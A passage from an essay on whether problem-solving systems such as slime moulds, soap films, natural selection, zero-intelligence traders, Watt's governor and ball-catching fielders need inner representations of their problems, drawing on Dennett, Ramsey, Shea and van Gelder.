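The convergence proof therefore describes an organism that behaves more regularly than the real mould. In Bonifaci's later paper, *A revised model of fluid transport optimization in Physarum polycephalum* (2016), the model converges to the shortest path from any starting condition, with a wider range of response functions. This makes the result more robust, but a model that always finds the shortest path fits the mould's actual mistakes less well. *Applications to Biological Networks of Adaptive Hagen-Poiseuille Flow on Graphs* (2023) raises the physical objection that the Tero model does not conserve the total volume of fluid. In the two-tube example, more than half the fluid in the tubes disappears by the end, whereas in the real organism most of the body gathers on the food.

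Proverbio and Giordano (2025), in *Threshold sensing yields optimal path formation in Physarum polycephalum*, get the same behaviour from a different mechanism. They model the mould as an electrical circuit whose links let almost nothing through until the pressure difference reaches a threshold. They prove that if the threshold is perfectly sharp, all the flow takes the path with the smallest sum of thresholds, provided only one path has that sum. This is the shortest path when the threshold depends only on length. Less sharp thresholds leave side branches, as real moulds often do. If the links are ordinary fixed resistors, the flow spreads through the entire maze. Their equation has the same form as one that describes lightning.

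### Soap films

A soap film also settles into a shape through local forces, and according to computer science folklore it can solve a much harder problem, finding a Steiner tree. The Steiner tree of a set of points on a flat surface is the shortest network of straight lines that joins them, with extra junctions allowed between the points. The story goes that if someone dips two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water, the film quickly forms the Steiner tree of the pegs, because that shape has the least energy.

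It would be astonishing if this were reliable, because finding Steiner trees is NP-hard. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, so that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

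Bringsjord and Taylor argued in a paper called "P=NP" that P equals NP because of how soap films behave. They reasoned that finding a Steiner tree is NP-hard, yet soap films form one quickly. Soap films obey classical physics, and an ordinary computer can simulate classical physics without taking vastly longer, so they concluded that an ordinary computer can solve NP-hard problems quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who summarises the argument in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), at first took the paper for a parody.

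The weak step in the argument is the claim that soap films find the shortest tree. Critics pointed out that a film can settle into a shape that no small change would shorten, even though a quite different shape would be shorter. A rock can get stuck in a mountain crevice in the same way, because it would have to roll up before it could roll further down. A defender of the argument then offered a gentleman's bet that nobody could cite an experiment in which soap films had missed the shortest tree. Aaronson couldn't find one, so he did an experiment himself with glass plates, copper rods, suction cups and liquid soap, using between three and seven pegs.

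With three or four pegs, the film usually found the best tree, but it did worse with more. Dipping the same pegs again could give an entirely different tree. Some films left out a peg. Others contained a triangular bubble, which never occurs in a Steiner tree and which Aaronson thought much harder to blame on clumsy peg placement. Some films started in a poor shape and relaxed into a better one over around ten seconds, even with only four or five pegs. Aaronson reported no success rates for this home experiment, so we can't tell how quickly the films get worse as pegs are added. But the failures are enough to refute the claim that the film always finds the best tree.

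The film can get stuck in much the same way as a modelled mould with an exponent above 1, which can settle permanently on a longer route. At an exponent of 1, the mould model has no such traps, because its local rule happens to suit the shortest-path problem. Someone who had seen only films with three pegs, or only mazes with one much shorter branch, would have had good reason to expect success on harder cases, but would have been wrong.

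### Is the mould comparing, remembering or computing?

In the 2007 model, each tube changes only in response to its own flow. Tubes affect one another through pressure, since more fluid in one leaves less for the rest. The shortest path survives even though nothing in the model adds up the length of a route or stores a map of the maze. When all the tubes start open and the exponent is 1, the network is clearly an optimising system by Flint's definition.

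Proverbio and Giordano describe the living mould as "comparing multiple alternative routes at the same time". That's fair in the sense that the mould lies in all the routes at once and keeps one, but "comparing" describes the result rather than what happens in the tubes. A row of five forks, each with a short and a long branch, makes 32 routes out of ten tubes. The model describes this maze with ten conductivities, one for each tube, and has no score for any route.

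A better reply is that the network has a memory. A tube's conductivity depends on how much fluid passed through it earlier, and it affects where fluid goes next. Tero and colleagues call this information processing and conclude that it needs no "central processing unit". The network does seem to have a memory if that means only that past events cause changes that affect later ones, but so does a river that deepens its own bed. The threshold model suggests that finding the path doesn't require even this kind of memory. Its links respond to the present pressure by a fixed rule, and Proverbio and Giordano cite electrical measurements of the mould as support for emphasising this response over memory. However, their model is only loosely tied to biology, and its parameters don't correspond to measurable properties of the mould.

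The conductivities also hold rather little information. At step 10 in the two-tube example, they show that one tube carries nearly all the fluid, but not how long either tube is, which is set by the corridors. If someone blocks the short tube at that point, all the fluid goes through the long one, whose conductivity jumps from 0.044 to 0.522 in a single step. Like the water in the lanes, the model adapts only after the blockage. A representation has to be able to be wrong, and a tube can't misrepresent the length of the corridor it lies in, so a mould filling a maze is not a full-size map of it.

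Wild moulds have something more like a map, because they leave a trail of slime as they crawl. Dębińska (2026), in *Model organism as boundary object*, describes this trail as an external memory of places they have already visited. The trail can't explain the maze result, though, because the mould had already been in every corridor before the food arrived, so a trail would not have distinguished one corridor from another.

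Findings like these have encouraged the study of basal cognition, which looks for the simplest requirements for abilities such as learning and problem solving. *A minimal model of cognition based on oscillatory and current-based reinforcement processes* (2025) builds a minimal model of cognition from rhythms and from channels that strengthen with use, both of which the mould has. *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms* (2025) reviews "decision-like behaviours" in slime moulds, pea plants and other organisms without neurons, and argues that they challenge many standard assumptions about decision-making. But when the maze paper came out, NPR's *slime mould smarts* (2000) reported that slime mould experts considered the result "far from remarkable".

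Much of this disagreement is about how widely to use the word "cognition". Using it more widely does not support von Osten's inference from right answers to an inner representation. If the mould counts as a problem solver with a simple mind, then at least one mind can solve a maze without representing it, which makes success weaker evidence of a representation.

### Whose problem was it?

Dębińska objects instead to how researchers make slime moulds and human networks comparable. In 2024 she watched a project in Toulouse that used 700 dishes of slime mould to look for ways to improve internet infrastructure. The researchers fixed the positions of the food, photographed the dishes after 48 hours, redrew the tubes as straight lines in diagrams, and summarised the diagrams with a few numbers, such as cost and robustness. She argues that these steps create the likeness between the two kinds of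 network rather than reveal an existing one. She adds that such diagrams explain little about causes, since many different processes can produce the same network.

The Tokyo experiment fits her description. Tero and colleagues chose the cities, the placement of the lights and the standard of success, and they gave the mould a large extra food source outside the map to absorb its surplus. The mould also doesn't always find the shortest path. *Convergence of the Non-Uniform Physarum Dynamics* (Karrenbauer, Kolev and Mehlhorn, 2019) describes an experiment in which Nakagaki and others lit two thirds of a plate and put food at opposite corners. The mould grew a bent tube that was longer than a straight one but had less of its length in the light. In the matching model, tubes in the light decay faster, and simulations end on the path that is shortest when lit stretches are counted as longer than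 they are.

The experimenters set the mould's problem, but examiners also set the problems in exams, and we still credit pupils with their answers. Nobody in the Tokyo experiment showed the mould where the tracks ran, whereas Clever Hans's questioners gave away the answers. Moulds also link up food in the forest, where short, thick tubes move nutrients most efficiently. The experimenters' role matters more when we judge how reliable the mould is. In Toulouse, the researchers excluded from their analysis some moulds that had left their dishes and wandered over the incubator walls.

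## Search without foresight: evolution, craft traditions and markets

The slime mould's habit of widening busy tubes presumably evolved by natural selection. Selection is a form of search in which nothing judges a candidate in advance. Offspring differ slightly from their parents, and these differences arise regardless of whether they will help. Organisms whose differences suit their surroundings leave more offspring, which inherit the differences. Nobody measures the results or decides what to keep, as the farmhand did when he tried a new way to the village each day and counted his steps.

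Keeping improvements makes a blind search much faster. Suppose a design has 20 switches and works best when all of them are on. Setting all the switches at random would take about a million tries on average, because there are 2<sup>20</sup> possible settings. Now suppose that all the switches start off, and that each try flips one at random and undoes the flip if the design gets worse. When *k* switches are still off, the chance of flipping one of them is *k*/20, so the next improvement takes 20/*k* tries on average. The whole search takes

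20/20 + 20/19 + … + 20/2 + 20/1 ≈ 72 tries

This saving depends on the problem. If the design works only with all 20 switches on, and every other setting is equally useless, there are no improvements to keep and the search takes about a million tries again.

### The eye and the nerve

Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, argued that an eye can evolve through small steps that each improve vision, whereas critics of Darwin have long claimed that an eye is useless until it is complete. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one, which can detect light but not its direction. If the patch sinks into a pit, the rim shades some of the cells, so each cell receives light from fewer directions. Once the pit is about as deep as it is wide, narrowing its opening sharpens the image more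 than deepening it further does. A very narrow opening lets in too little light, but a lens can solve that problem, and it can form gradually as the protein in the opening becomes denser, until the eye resembles that of a fish.

They divided this path into steps that each changed some length, width or protein density by 1%, and counted 1,829 steps. Multiplied together, these come to 1.01<sup>1829</sup>, or about an 80-million-fold change. To turn steps into generations, they assumed that half the variation in a trait is heritable, that the trait varies by only 1% around its average, and that selection is very weak, with an intensity of 0.01. The change per generation is the product of the three:

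0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.005%

At that rate, an 80-million-fold change takes about 364,000 generations. For a small animal that breeds once a year, that is less than 364,000 years, a very short time in the history of life.

Nilsson and Pelger's model of the eye is theoretical, as *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out, although people often describe it as a computer simulation of evolution. Nothing in it varies at random or gets stuck. They used optics to work out the sequence of shapes themselves, then calculated how fast selection could move along it. The model is therefore good evidence that an uphill path exists and that time is not the obstacle. But it assumes that useful variation keeps turning up and that selection always favours a sharper image, and it leaves out the nerves and brain that have to use the image. The eye suits its task because the physics of light makes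 small changes useful, and because generations of animals did better or worse depending on the eyes they had.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls the voice box, shows how evolution can miss a better design when the intermediate steps aren't improvements. On the left side of the body, the nerve branches off in the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart, and runs back up the neck. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. In the fish-like ancestors of mammals, the matching nerve ran straight to the gills, passing behind an artery on the way. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down, the artery pulled the nerve with it. Making the nerve slightly longer was always a small change, but moving it to the other side of the artery would have meant rearranging the embryo, with no useful halfway stage.

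An engineer with foresight would have rerouted the nerve before the neck grew. We know the direct route works because in a few people an artery on the right side develops abnormally and the right-hand nerve runs straight to the voice box. Selection got stuck on the longer route, just as Aaronson's soap films got stuck in shapes that no small change would shorten.

Selection can also fail to spread the best design to everyone, even when that design already exists. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, while two copies cause severe disease. Suppose that, where malaria is common, the chance of surviving to have children is 100% with one copy, 90% with none and 20% with two. Selection then keeps the sickle-cell version at one in nine copies of the gene. Only about one newborn in five has the best combination, and average survival is 91.1%, barely better than the 90%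 it would be without the sickle-cell version. Selection can't make everyone a one-copy carrier, because on average half the children of two such parents inherit two copies or none.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin wrote in 1979 that "there is no theoretical principle that assures optimization as a consequence of selection". The philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes this approvingly in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), arguing that selection can only filter, so the most we can say is that a suitable variant will spread if one appears. His example is snails whose parasites castrate them. A critic had claimed that theory predicts the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett replies that they may not, in which case the parasites may wipe out their hosts and themselves, or the two may continue in an uneasy cycle. Showing that a trait is optimal therefore requires measuring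 how well it works, not just knowing that it evolved.

### Reasons that nobody has

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which benefits it because its foster parents then bring it all their food. The chick is blind and a few hours old, and presumably doesn't know this reason. Its parents needn't know it either, and natural selection has no mind. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales, because they explain why a trait exists although nobody had them in mind. The chick has what he calls competence without comprehension, since it does the right thing without understanding why.

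Critics, including the philosophers Ringen and Bennett, have asked whether such reasons exist in nature or only in the minds of biologists. Ringen thought that a biologist could establish what a trait was selected for without mentioning what "Mother Nature had in mind", and that Dennett had to choose between explaining purposes away and accepting them as fully real. Bennett thought that we could establish what an animal has in mind without appealing to its evolution, and he wanted Dennett to say which systems really have purposes.

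Dennett argues that natural selection differs from engineers in degree. By his critics' standard, a system with real purposes would respond to what is appropriate in any new situation, on principle rather than by luck. He says that no such system exists, "human or otherwise", just as no bearing is free of friction. Some engineers are stuck in their habits and find the right design only if it happens to occur to them, while others have brilliant insights into why one design beats another. He makes the same argument about mistakes. Whether a vending machine that rejects a coin has made an error depends on what its users want from it, and he challenges his critics to show that more complicated cases work differently.

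This reply makes it harder to dismiss evolution's reasons as mere interpretation while treating human reasons as plain fact, but it does so partly by lowering the status of human reasons, which many philosophers would resist. A difference of degree can also be very large. Even a mediocre engineer can reject a bridge design before anyone builds it, whereas natural selection acts only on animals that have lived.

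A better argument that free-floating rationales are more than an observer's interpretation is that we can use them to make predictions. If eyes exist because they provide information about the surroundings, animals that live in permanent darkness should tend to lose them, and many cave fish have. Such a reason is a fact about which differences affected survival in the past. That fact is enough to explain the cuckoo's behaviour, but it doesn't support step 3 of von Osten's reasoning, because it can be true without anything in the cuckoo representing it.

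In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett writes that if we can explain a competence without comprehension, we should not "indulge in extravagant anthropomorphism". The psychologist Lloyd Morgan had earlier given his colleagues a similar rule: not to credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain what it did. Clever Hans's admirers would have avoided their mistake if they had followed either rule.

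Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett’s Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, argues that such rules depend on strong assumptions about which kinds of minds exist and how they evolved. Evolution can support the opposite presumption, because if a chimpanzee and a human behave alike, the simplest explanation may be that they inherited the same mental process from a common ancestor. She also notes that few if any single actions require sophisticated thought. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore prevent us from attributing comprehension to people too.

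Dennett avoids that result by arguing that words changed human minds, so that only people can fully think about their own ways of thinking. Clatterbuck replies that early humans may have needed to grasp abstract relations before words could help them much. If they did, some comprehension came before language, and other animals might have it too. If they didn't, Dennett has to explain where that grasp came from. Given her argument, the rule is still useful as a caution against reading too much into a single performance, but it is a much weaker reason to conclude that an animal lacks understanding.

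### Wheels that got faster

People have foresight, but anthropologists disagree about how much of our technology depends on it. According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, humans make good tools because we are unusually good at reasoning about causes. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, tools such as bows and kayaks are too complicated to design that way. On this view, people copy what works, occasionally hit on an improvement and pass it on, so the design gets better over generations even if nobody knows why it works.

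In 2019, Maxime Derex and his colleagues published an experiment that tested this with students in Lille. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels. Each student had five tries at making the wheel faster, then handed the last two designs and their speeds to the next student. There were 14 chains of five students. The students' pay depended on their own wheels and on those of the next person in the chain.

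Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily when the weights are close to the axle, but it gets a better start when the top and right-hand weights are farther out, so the best wheel is a compromise. After their five tries, the students saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would win, or whether there would be no difference. Half the pairs tested the first principle and half the second. Someone guessing at random would get about 3.3 right.

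On their last try, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the wheel to roll down. The fifth students averaged 145.7 metres per hour, or just under 25 seconds. The best possible speed was about 154 metres per hour. The students' understanding did not improve as the wheels did, with the first students scoring 4.60 out of 10 on average and the fifth 4.47.

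In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels got faster at about the same rate, and understanding again changed little, though the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 got one that covered both principles, while 32 got one that covered a single principle and 18 got an irrelevant one. Students whose inherited theory covered one principle did better on that half of the test and worse on the other. They also tried a narrower range of wheels. Some students without any theory happened to try only one type of wheel, and their understanding was lopsided in the same way, so the theories probably did harm by limiting what people tried.

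The experiment shows that a design can improve a great deal while measured understanding stays low, but understanding may still have contributed. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, who praised the study but said that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. He pointed out that the students didn't tinker at random, since they avoided arrangements that were bad in both respects. Derex and his colleagues agree that good intuitions about where to put the weights probably sped up the improvement. The first students in the chains also scored above chance, so they had some understanding.

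The finding that understanding stayed flat is also rather imprecise. The estimated change in test score per generation was close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from −0.34 to +0.25. Over four handovers, the upper end would add a full point to a score of about 4.6. François Osiurak and his colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding increased as the wheels improved. They concluded that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how objects act on one another, matters for improving tools as well as for copying them. But their result doesn't settle whether understanding improved the wheels or better wheels improved understanding, because people who inherit faster wheels also have better examples to learn from.

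Students with an unfamiliar wheel may be a poor guide to craftsmen who have used a tool all their lives. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood therefore studied bow makers among the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, to see what they knew about their bows. (Boyd had also worked on the wheel experiment.) The makers understood some, but not all, of the mechanics. This counts against both the view that tradition alone produces good bows and the view that making one requires a full theory of bows.

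In the wheel experiment, the fit between design and problem came mostly from timing every wheel on the track and passing on the results. Keeping the best of many tries works well on a problem this small. Even if a chain had understood nothing and chosen all 25 of its wheels at random, on average only about 4% of the possible wheels would have beaten its best one. A bow has many more features that affect one another, and random changes would ruin most bows. Partial understanding is probably more useful there, because it helps the maker rule out changes that are unlikely to help.

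### Traders who bid at random

In a market, the problem is to decide who should trade with whom. The total gain is largest when the goods go from the sellers who can supply them most cheaply to the buyers who value them most. A market's allocative efficiency is the share of this maximum gain that it achieves. Nobody in the market knows everyone's costs and values, and textbooks usually explain efficiency by assuming that each trader tries to maximise profit.

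In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recounts how he came to doubt this explanation. In the late 1980s, he taught a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded with one another, then wrote programs to trade for them, and asked him to enter a program of his own. He and Dan Gode wrote one whose strategy was a single line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and didn't learn. Twelve copies, six buying and six selling, reached an efficiency of about 99%, virtually the same as the students'. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

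Gode and Sunder (1993) tested trading programs that they called zero-intelligence traders. The programs were banned from trading at a loss, a rule Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint. They used a continuous double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can ask at any time. When a bid meets an ask, the two trade at whichever price came first, and all other offers lapse. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, they concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes how Gode and Sunder also tested traders who picked any price from 1 to 200, even one that would make a loss. Without the budget constraint, efficiency was no more than about 90% and prices did not settle.

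A simpler auction shows how rules can make random bids efficient. A seller has one item that costs him nothing. One buyer values it at $100, and everyone in a large crowd values it at a lower amount, *v* dollars. Each person bids at random between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. Someone in the crowd will bid very close to *v*, so the first buyer wins only if she bids above *v*. She loses with probability *v*/100, and if she does, the market loses 100 − *v* dollars of value.

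| Value to the crowd | Chance that the wrong buyer wins | Gain lost if so | Expected efficiency | Efficiency if a random person gets the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | $90 | 91% | 10% |
| $50 | 50% | $50 | 75% | 50% |
| $90 | 90% | $10 | 91% | 90% |

The more a mistake costs in this auction, the less often it happens, although no bidder is trying to achieve this. Sunder gives a worst-case efficiency of 75% for an auction where the highest bid wins and bidders must honour their bids. Letting sellers make offers as well raises the worst case to 81%, provided the traders can keep making new offers. With only one round it is 50%, because even when a buyer and seller ought to trade, the buyer may bid less than the seller asks.

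These repeated offers are a search, in which the traders produce random prices and the auction keeps the pairs where the bid is at least as high as the ask. The rule that cancels all offers after each trade, which Gode and Sunder described as a simplification, also gives every remaining trader a new random price. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated markets with 200 traders and found that average efficiency was 91.0% with this rule and 49.7% when each trader had only one chance to make an offer. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that learning makes traders much more efficient when they can't make another offer, and slightly less efficient when they can. So the auction can make up for the traders' lack of intelligence only if it gives them many chances to make an offer.

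Efficiency is only one of the things that markets get right. Another is the price, which economic theory predicts will settle where supply equals demand. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price among random traders can be far from this prediction when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Suppose that ten sellers each have one item that costs them $100, and five buyers each value one at $150. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to $100. Random traders who refuse losses will trade at prices between $100 and $150, so their average price will be too high. Each trade still produces a combined gain of $50 for the buyer and seller, so efficiency can reach 100% while the price is wrong. Cliff and Bruten found that adding a simple form of learning brought the traders' behaviour much closer to that of people.

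Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that prices converge even in Gode and Sunder's own markets. In their simulations of random traders, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in experiments with people. They also object to the name "budget constraint". A real budget stops a buyer from spending more money than she has. She can still bring $200 to buy something worth $80 to her, and the organisers of a market can't forbid her to overpay, because they don't know what it is worth to her. A buyer who never bids above $80 is therefore showing a little rationality of her own, so part of the market's efficiency comes from the traders.

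The critics seem to be right about this, and Sunder now writes that his argument assumes traders who "have the judgment to avoid losses". But avoiding losses takes very little judgment. Each program needs to know only what its own next item is worth or costs, even though the best allocation depends on all twelve traders. The bids bring this scattered information into the auction, and the rules turn it into a good allocation. Sunder suggests that the rules may have evolved in human societies because they were useful to the people who traded by them. If so, the traders who first adopted them needn't have known why they worked.

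## Representation: when an inner state stands for something

The bids in Gode and Sunder's auction depended on what the items were worth to the traders, but one thing can depend on another without standing for it, as puddles depend on rain. Step 3 of von Osten's reasoning holds that a system with right answers contains a representation of the problem, so this step needs a way to tell representations from ordinary causes and effects. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) reports that nearly all philosophers agree that a representation stands in for something else, but that they disagree about what standing in requires.

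### What a representation has to do

Ramsey's job description challenge, from *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), requires anyone who says that a physical system contains representations to explain, in mechanical or computational terms, how they function as representations. The book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, compares this with a biologist calling a structure a pump when all it does is absorb a chemical, which makes it a sponge.

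The chapter also separates what a representation is about from what makes it a representation. A compass needle is about north because its position depends on magnetic north. It works as a representation because a traveller reads it to find the way. Someone could understand the magnetism without knowing what a compass is for. There is no traveller inside a brain to read its states, so we need to explain what makes them representations in terms of a job that a mere mechanism could do.

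Many scientists call a brain cell a representation of whatever reliably makes it fire. Ramsey thinks such a cell only passes on a signal, as a switch does. The immune system also responds reliably to infections, but we don't say that its job is to represent them. Other philosophers think Ramsey dismisses these cells too quickly, and that they can represent things when they are part of a larger cognitive system. The same dispute arises when researchers read a board position from the internal activity of a trained network.

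A model that a system uses in place of the thing modelled does pass Ramsey's test. Ramsey compares two driverless cars that each get round an S-shaped bend. One has rods at its sides, and when a wall pushes a rod in, the car steers away from the wall. The other carries a groove with the same shape as the road, and a rudder sliding along the groove turns the front wheels. If someone rebuilds the road with a different bend, the car with rods can still get round, but the car with the groove drives into a wall because the groove misrepresents the new road. Someone could also slide the rudder along the groove in a garage to find out which way the road turns, whereas the rods are no use without walls.

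The possibility of error separates representing from merely varying together. A tree usually grows one ring a year, but if a drought year leaves no ring, the tree hasn't made a mistake. An error requires a standard, and many philosophers find that standard in the state's purpose. Ruth Millikan argued that a state can have a purpose even if it never achieves it. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, illustrates her view with a radiation alarm that has only given false alarms, because there has never been a leak. Its alarms still represent leaks because people use them as signs of leaks.

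Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, has a less demanding test for representation than Ramsey. He starts from outcomes that a system achieves reliably in varied conditions, and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has reinforced. An inner state represents something if a link between the two helps to explain directly how the system achieves such an outcome. For example, some cells in a frog's eye fire when a small dark blob moves past, and the frog's tongue shoots out. Their firing correlates with flies, dark blobs and patterns of light. But frogs have survived by catching flies, so the link with flies explains the success most directly. When a frog snaps at a pellet, we can explain the failure by saying that the state represented a fly and there wasn't one.

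The link may also be a match between two structures, as between a map and a landscape. Certain cells in a rat's brain, called place cells, each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. This alone is only a correlation. But when the rat is resting, cells for neighbouring spots tend to trigger one another, so the activity follows possible routes. The rat uses this activity to pick the shorter route to a reward. The connections between the cells match the layout of the places, and Shea counts them as representing that layout because the rat's brain uses the match. A match between the cells' colours and something in the room would not count, because nothing in the brain responds to the colours.

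Egan, in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that this account can't settle exactly what a state represents without considering what is useful to the people doing the explaining. Shea accepts that some vagueness remains, and his account doesn't decide whether the frog's cells represent flies or nutritious flying objects. That seems harmless for a frog, since nothing it does depends on the difference. But if Egan is right, step 3 is partly a claim about which descriptions of a system we find convenient.

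### The governor

The best-known test case is a part of a steam engine. A mill needs its engine to turn at a steady speed, but whenever workers disconnect a machine, the engine has less to push and speeds up. James Watt solved this with a device that millers already used in windmills, called a centrifugal governor. It works like this:

1. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, so when the flywheel speeds up, the spindle does too.
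2. Two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends hang from the spindle. The faster it turns, the farther they swing outwards and upwards.
3. The rising arms move a linkage that partly closes the steam valve.
4. With less steam, the engine slows down, and the arms sink a little. If it gets too slow, they sink farther and open the valve again.

Suppose each arm has length *l* and makes an angle *φ* with the spindle, which turns at a steady rate *ω*. The pull along the arm has to hold up the ball against gravity, *g*, and also keep it moving in a circle. These conditions together give

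cos *φ* = *g*/(*lω*²)

For arms half a metre long, the angle is about 28° at 45 turns a minute, 44° at 50 turns and 60° at 60 turns. Below about 42 turns a minute, the arms hang straight down, so their angle no longer shows how slowly the engine is turning.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computer that does the same job. The computer would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. It would contain numbers that stand for the speed. Watt's governor works without such numbers, and van Gelder thought that minds might too. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) develops the idea that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defends it as an open empirical hypothesis.

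Van Gelder called it misleading to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. He pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and that a correlation between the angle and the speed wouldn't be enough to make the angle a representation. Bechtel replies that the explanations don't have to use the word. Watt added the arms because a flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, and the arms turn the speed into something that can. Bechtel agrees that a correlation isn't enough, but says the angle also has a user, the valve, which uses it to regulate the steam.

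Van Gelder also denied that the angle of the arms properly correlates with the speed, because the arms take a moment to catch up each time the speed changes, and meanwhile their angle is already moving the valve. Bechtel answers that the angle is briefly inaccurate during this lag, as we should expect of something that can misrepresent. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship "much more subtle and complex" than one thing standing for another. Bechtel replies that a state can stand for something it is helping to change.

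Bechtel seems right that none of these arguments rules out a representation. Suppose a belt connects the flywheel to the spindle and starts to slip. The arms sink, the valve opens, and the engine races. We could say that the arms misrepresented the engine as slow, but it's hard to see what this adds to saying that the belt slipped, the arms sank and the valve opened. Van Gelder's own test for representations was whether describing a system in those terms explains more than we could before. The governor barely passes that test, if at all.

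The other criteria also give conflicting results for the governor. The arms look like one of Ramsey's relays. Shea mostly sets designed devices aside, but the governor comes close to meeting his conditions, because the link between arm angle and engine speed directly explains why the engine runs steadily. We might also think of the angle as an instruction to the valve. Ward argues that a state represents an instruction only if it can produce its result through different behaviour in different circumstances, as an intention to buy an ingredient can lead someone to the grocer or to a neighbour's door. A given arm angle always sets the same valve opening, so it would be what Ward calls a trigger.

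More elaborate mathematics doesn't settle whether the governor represents anything. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) redescribes the governor with equations from active inference, a theory of the brain in which a system acts to reduce the errors in its predictions. The governor fits these equations, and the paper takes this as a reason to think that the model in them may belong only to the observer's description.

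Whether or not we count the angle as a representation, it carries information to the valve only about the engine's speed around now. We can't use it to work out how fast the engine would go if someone disconnected another loom. If we do count it, step 3 becomes easy to satisfy but gives very little support to step 4, the claim that the system understands its problem.

### Running to catch a ball

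Fielders in baseball and cricket seem to need much more than a governor. A ball hit high comes down several seconds later and perhaps 80 metres away, and they get there in time. Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that someone who catches a ball "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations", and that something equivalent goes on below the level of consciousness. This reasoning repeats von Osten's step 3, inferring that the fielder's brain must contain a model of the ball's flight because the fielder reliably gets the right answer.

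In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman found that the fielder's view of the ball contains a simpler clue. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball comes straight towards the fielder with horizontal speed *v* and lands after *T* seconds. At time *t*, its height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and it still has a horizontal distance of *v*(*T* − *t*) to go. If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the angle at which he looks up is the height divided by that distance:

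tan *α* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt*/(2*v*)

The time remaining cancels out, so the tangent rises at the constant rate *g*/(2*v*). From anywhere else, the rate changes. The table shows a ball with a horizontal speed of 20 metres per second that lands after four seconds, 80 metres away (taking *g* as 10).

| Seconds after the hit | Height of the ball | Tangent from 80 m, where it lands | Tangent from 70 m | Tangent from 90 m |
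|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 m | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 20 m | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 15 m | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The tangent rises faster and faster for the fielder at 70 metres, so the ball will go over his head. It rises more and more slowly for the fielder at 90 metres, so the ball will drop in front of him. This suggests the rule that a fielder should run backwards if the rise is speeding up and forwards if it is slowing down, to keep the rate constant.

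A fielder who keeps the tangent rising at a steady rate will catch the ball, even if that rate isn't *g*/(2*v*). The fielder who starts at 70 metres can hold the rate at about 0.29 per second by running back at a steady 2.5 metres per second. He meets the ball after four seconds, having run ten metres. The rule works because the tangent is the ball's height divided by its distance from him. If the tangent is still rising steadily when the height reaches zero, the distance must have reached zero too. This reasoning doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path, so the rule works even when air resistance makes Chapman's formula inaccurate. The fielder does have to be fast enough, and he needs a further rule for running sideways when the ball is hit to one side.

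Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes tested whether people run like this. In experiments published in 1993 and 1996, they filmed skilled fielders running backwards or forwards to catch balls from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the tangent rising at a nearly constant rate. They were typically still running when the ball arrived, as the rule predicts. If they had known from the start where the ball would land, they would probably have sprinted there and waited.

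But a fielder who had predicted the landing point might also run just fast enough to get there in time, to save effort. To tell the two explanations apart, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (2009) had people catch virtual balls and changed the balls' vertical motion in mid-flight. Someone relying on an early prediction should keep running towards the wrong place, at least for a while. The catchers instead adjusted their running as the tangent rule predicts.

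### Where people do predict

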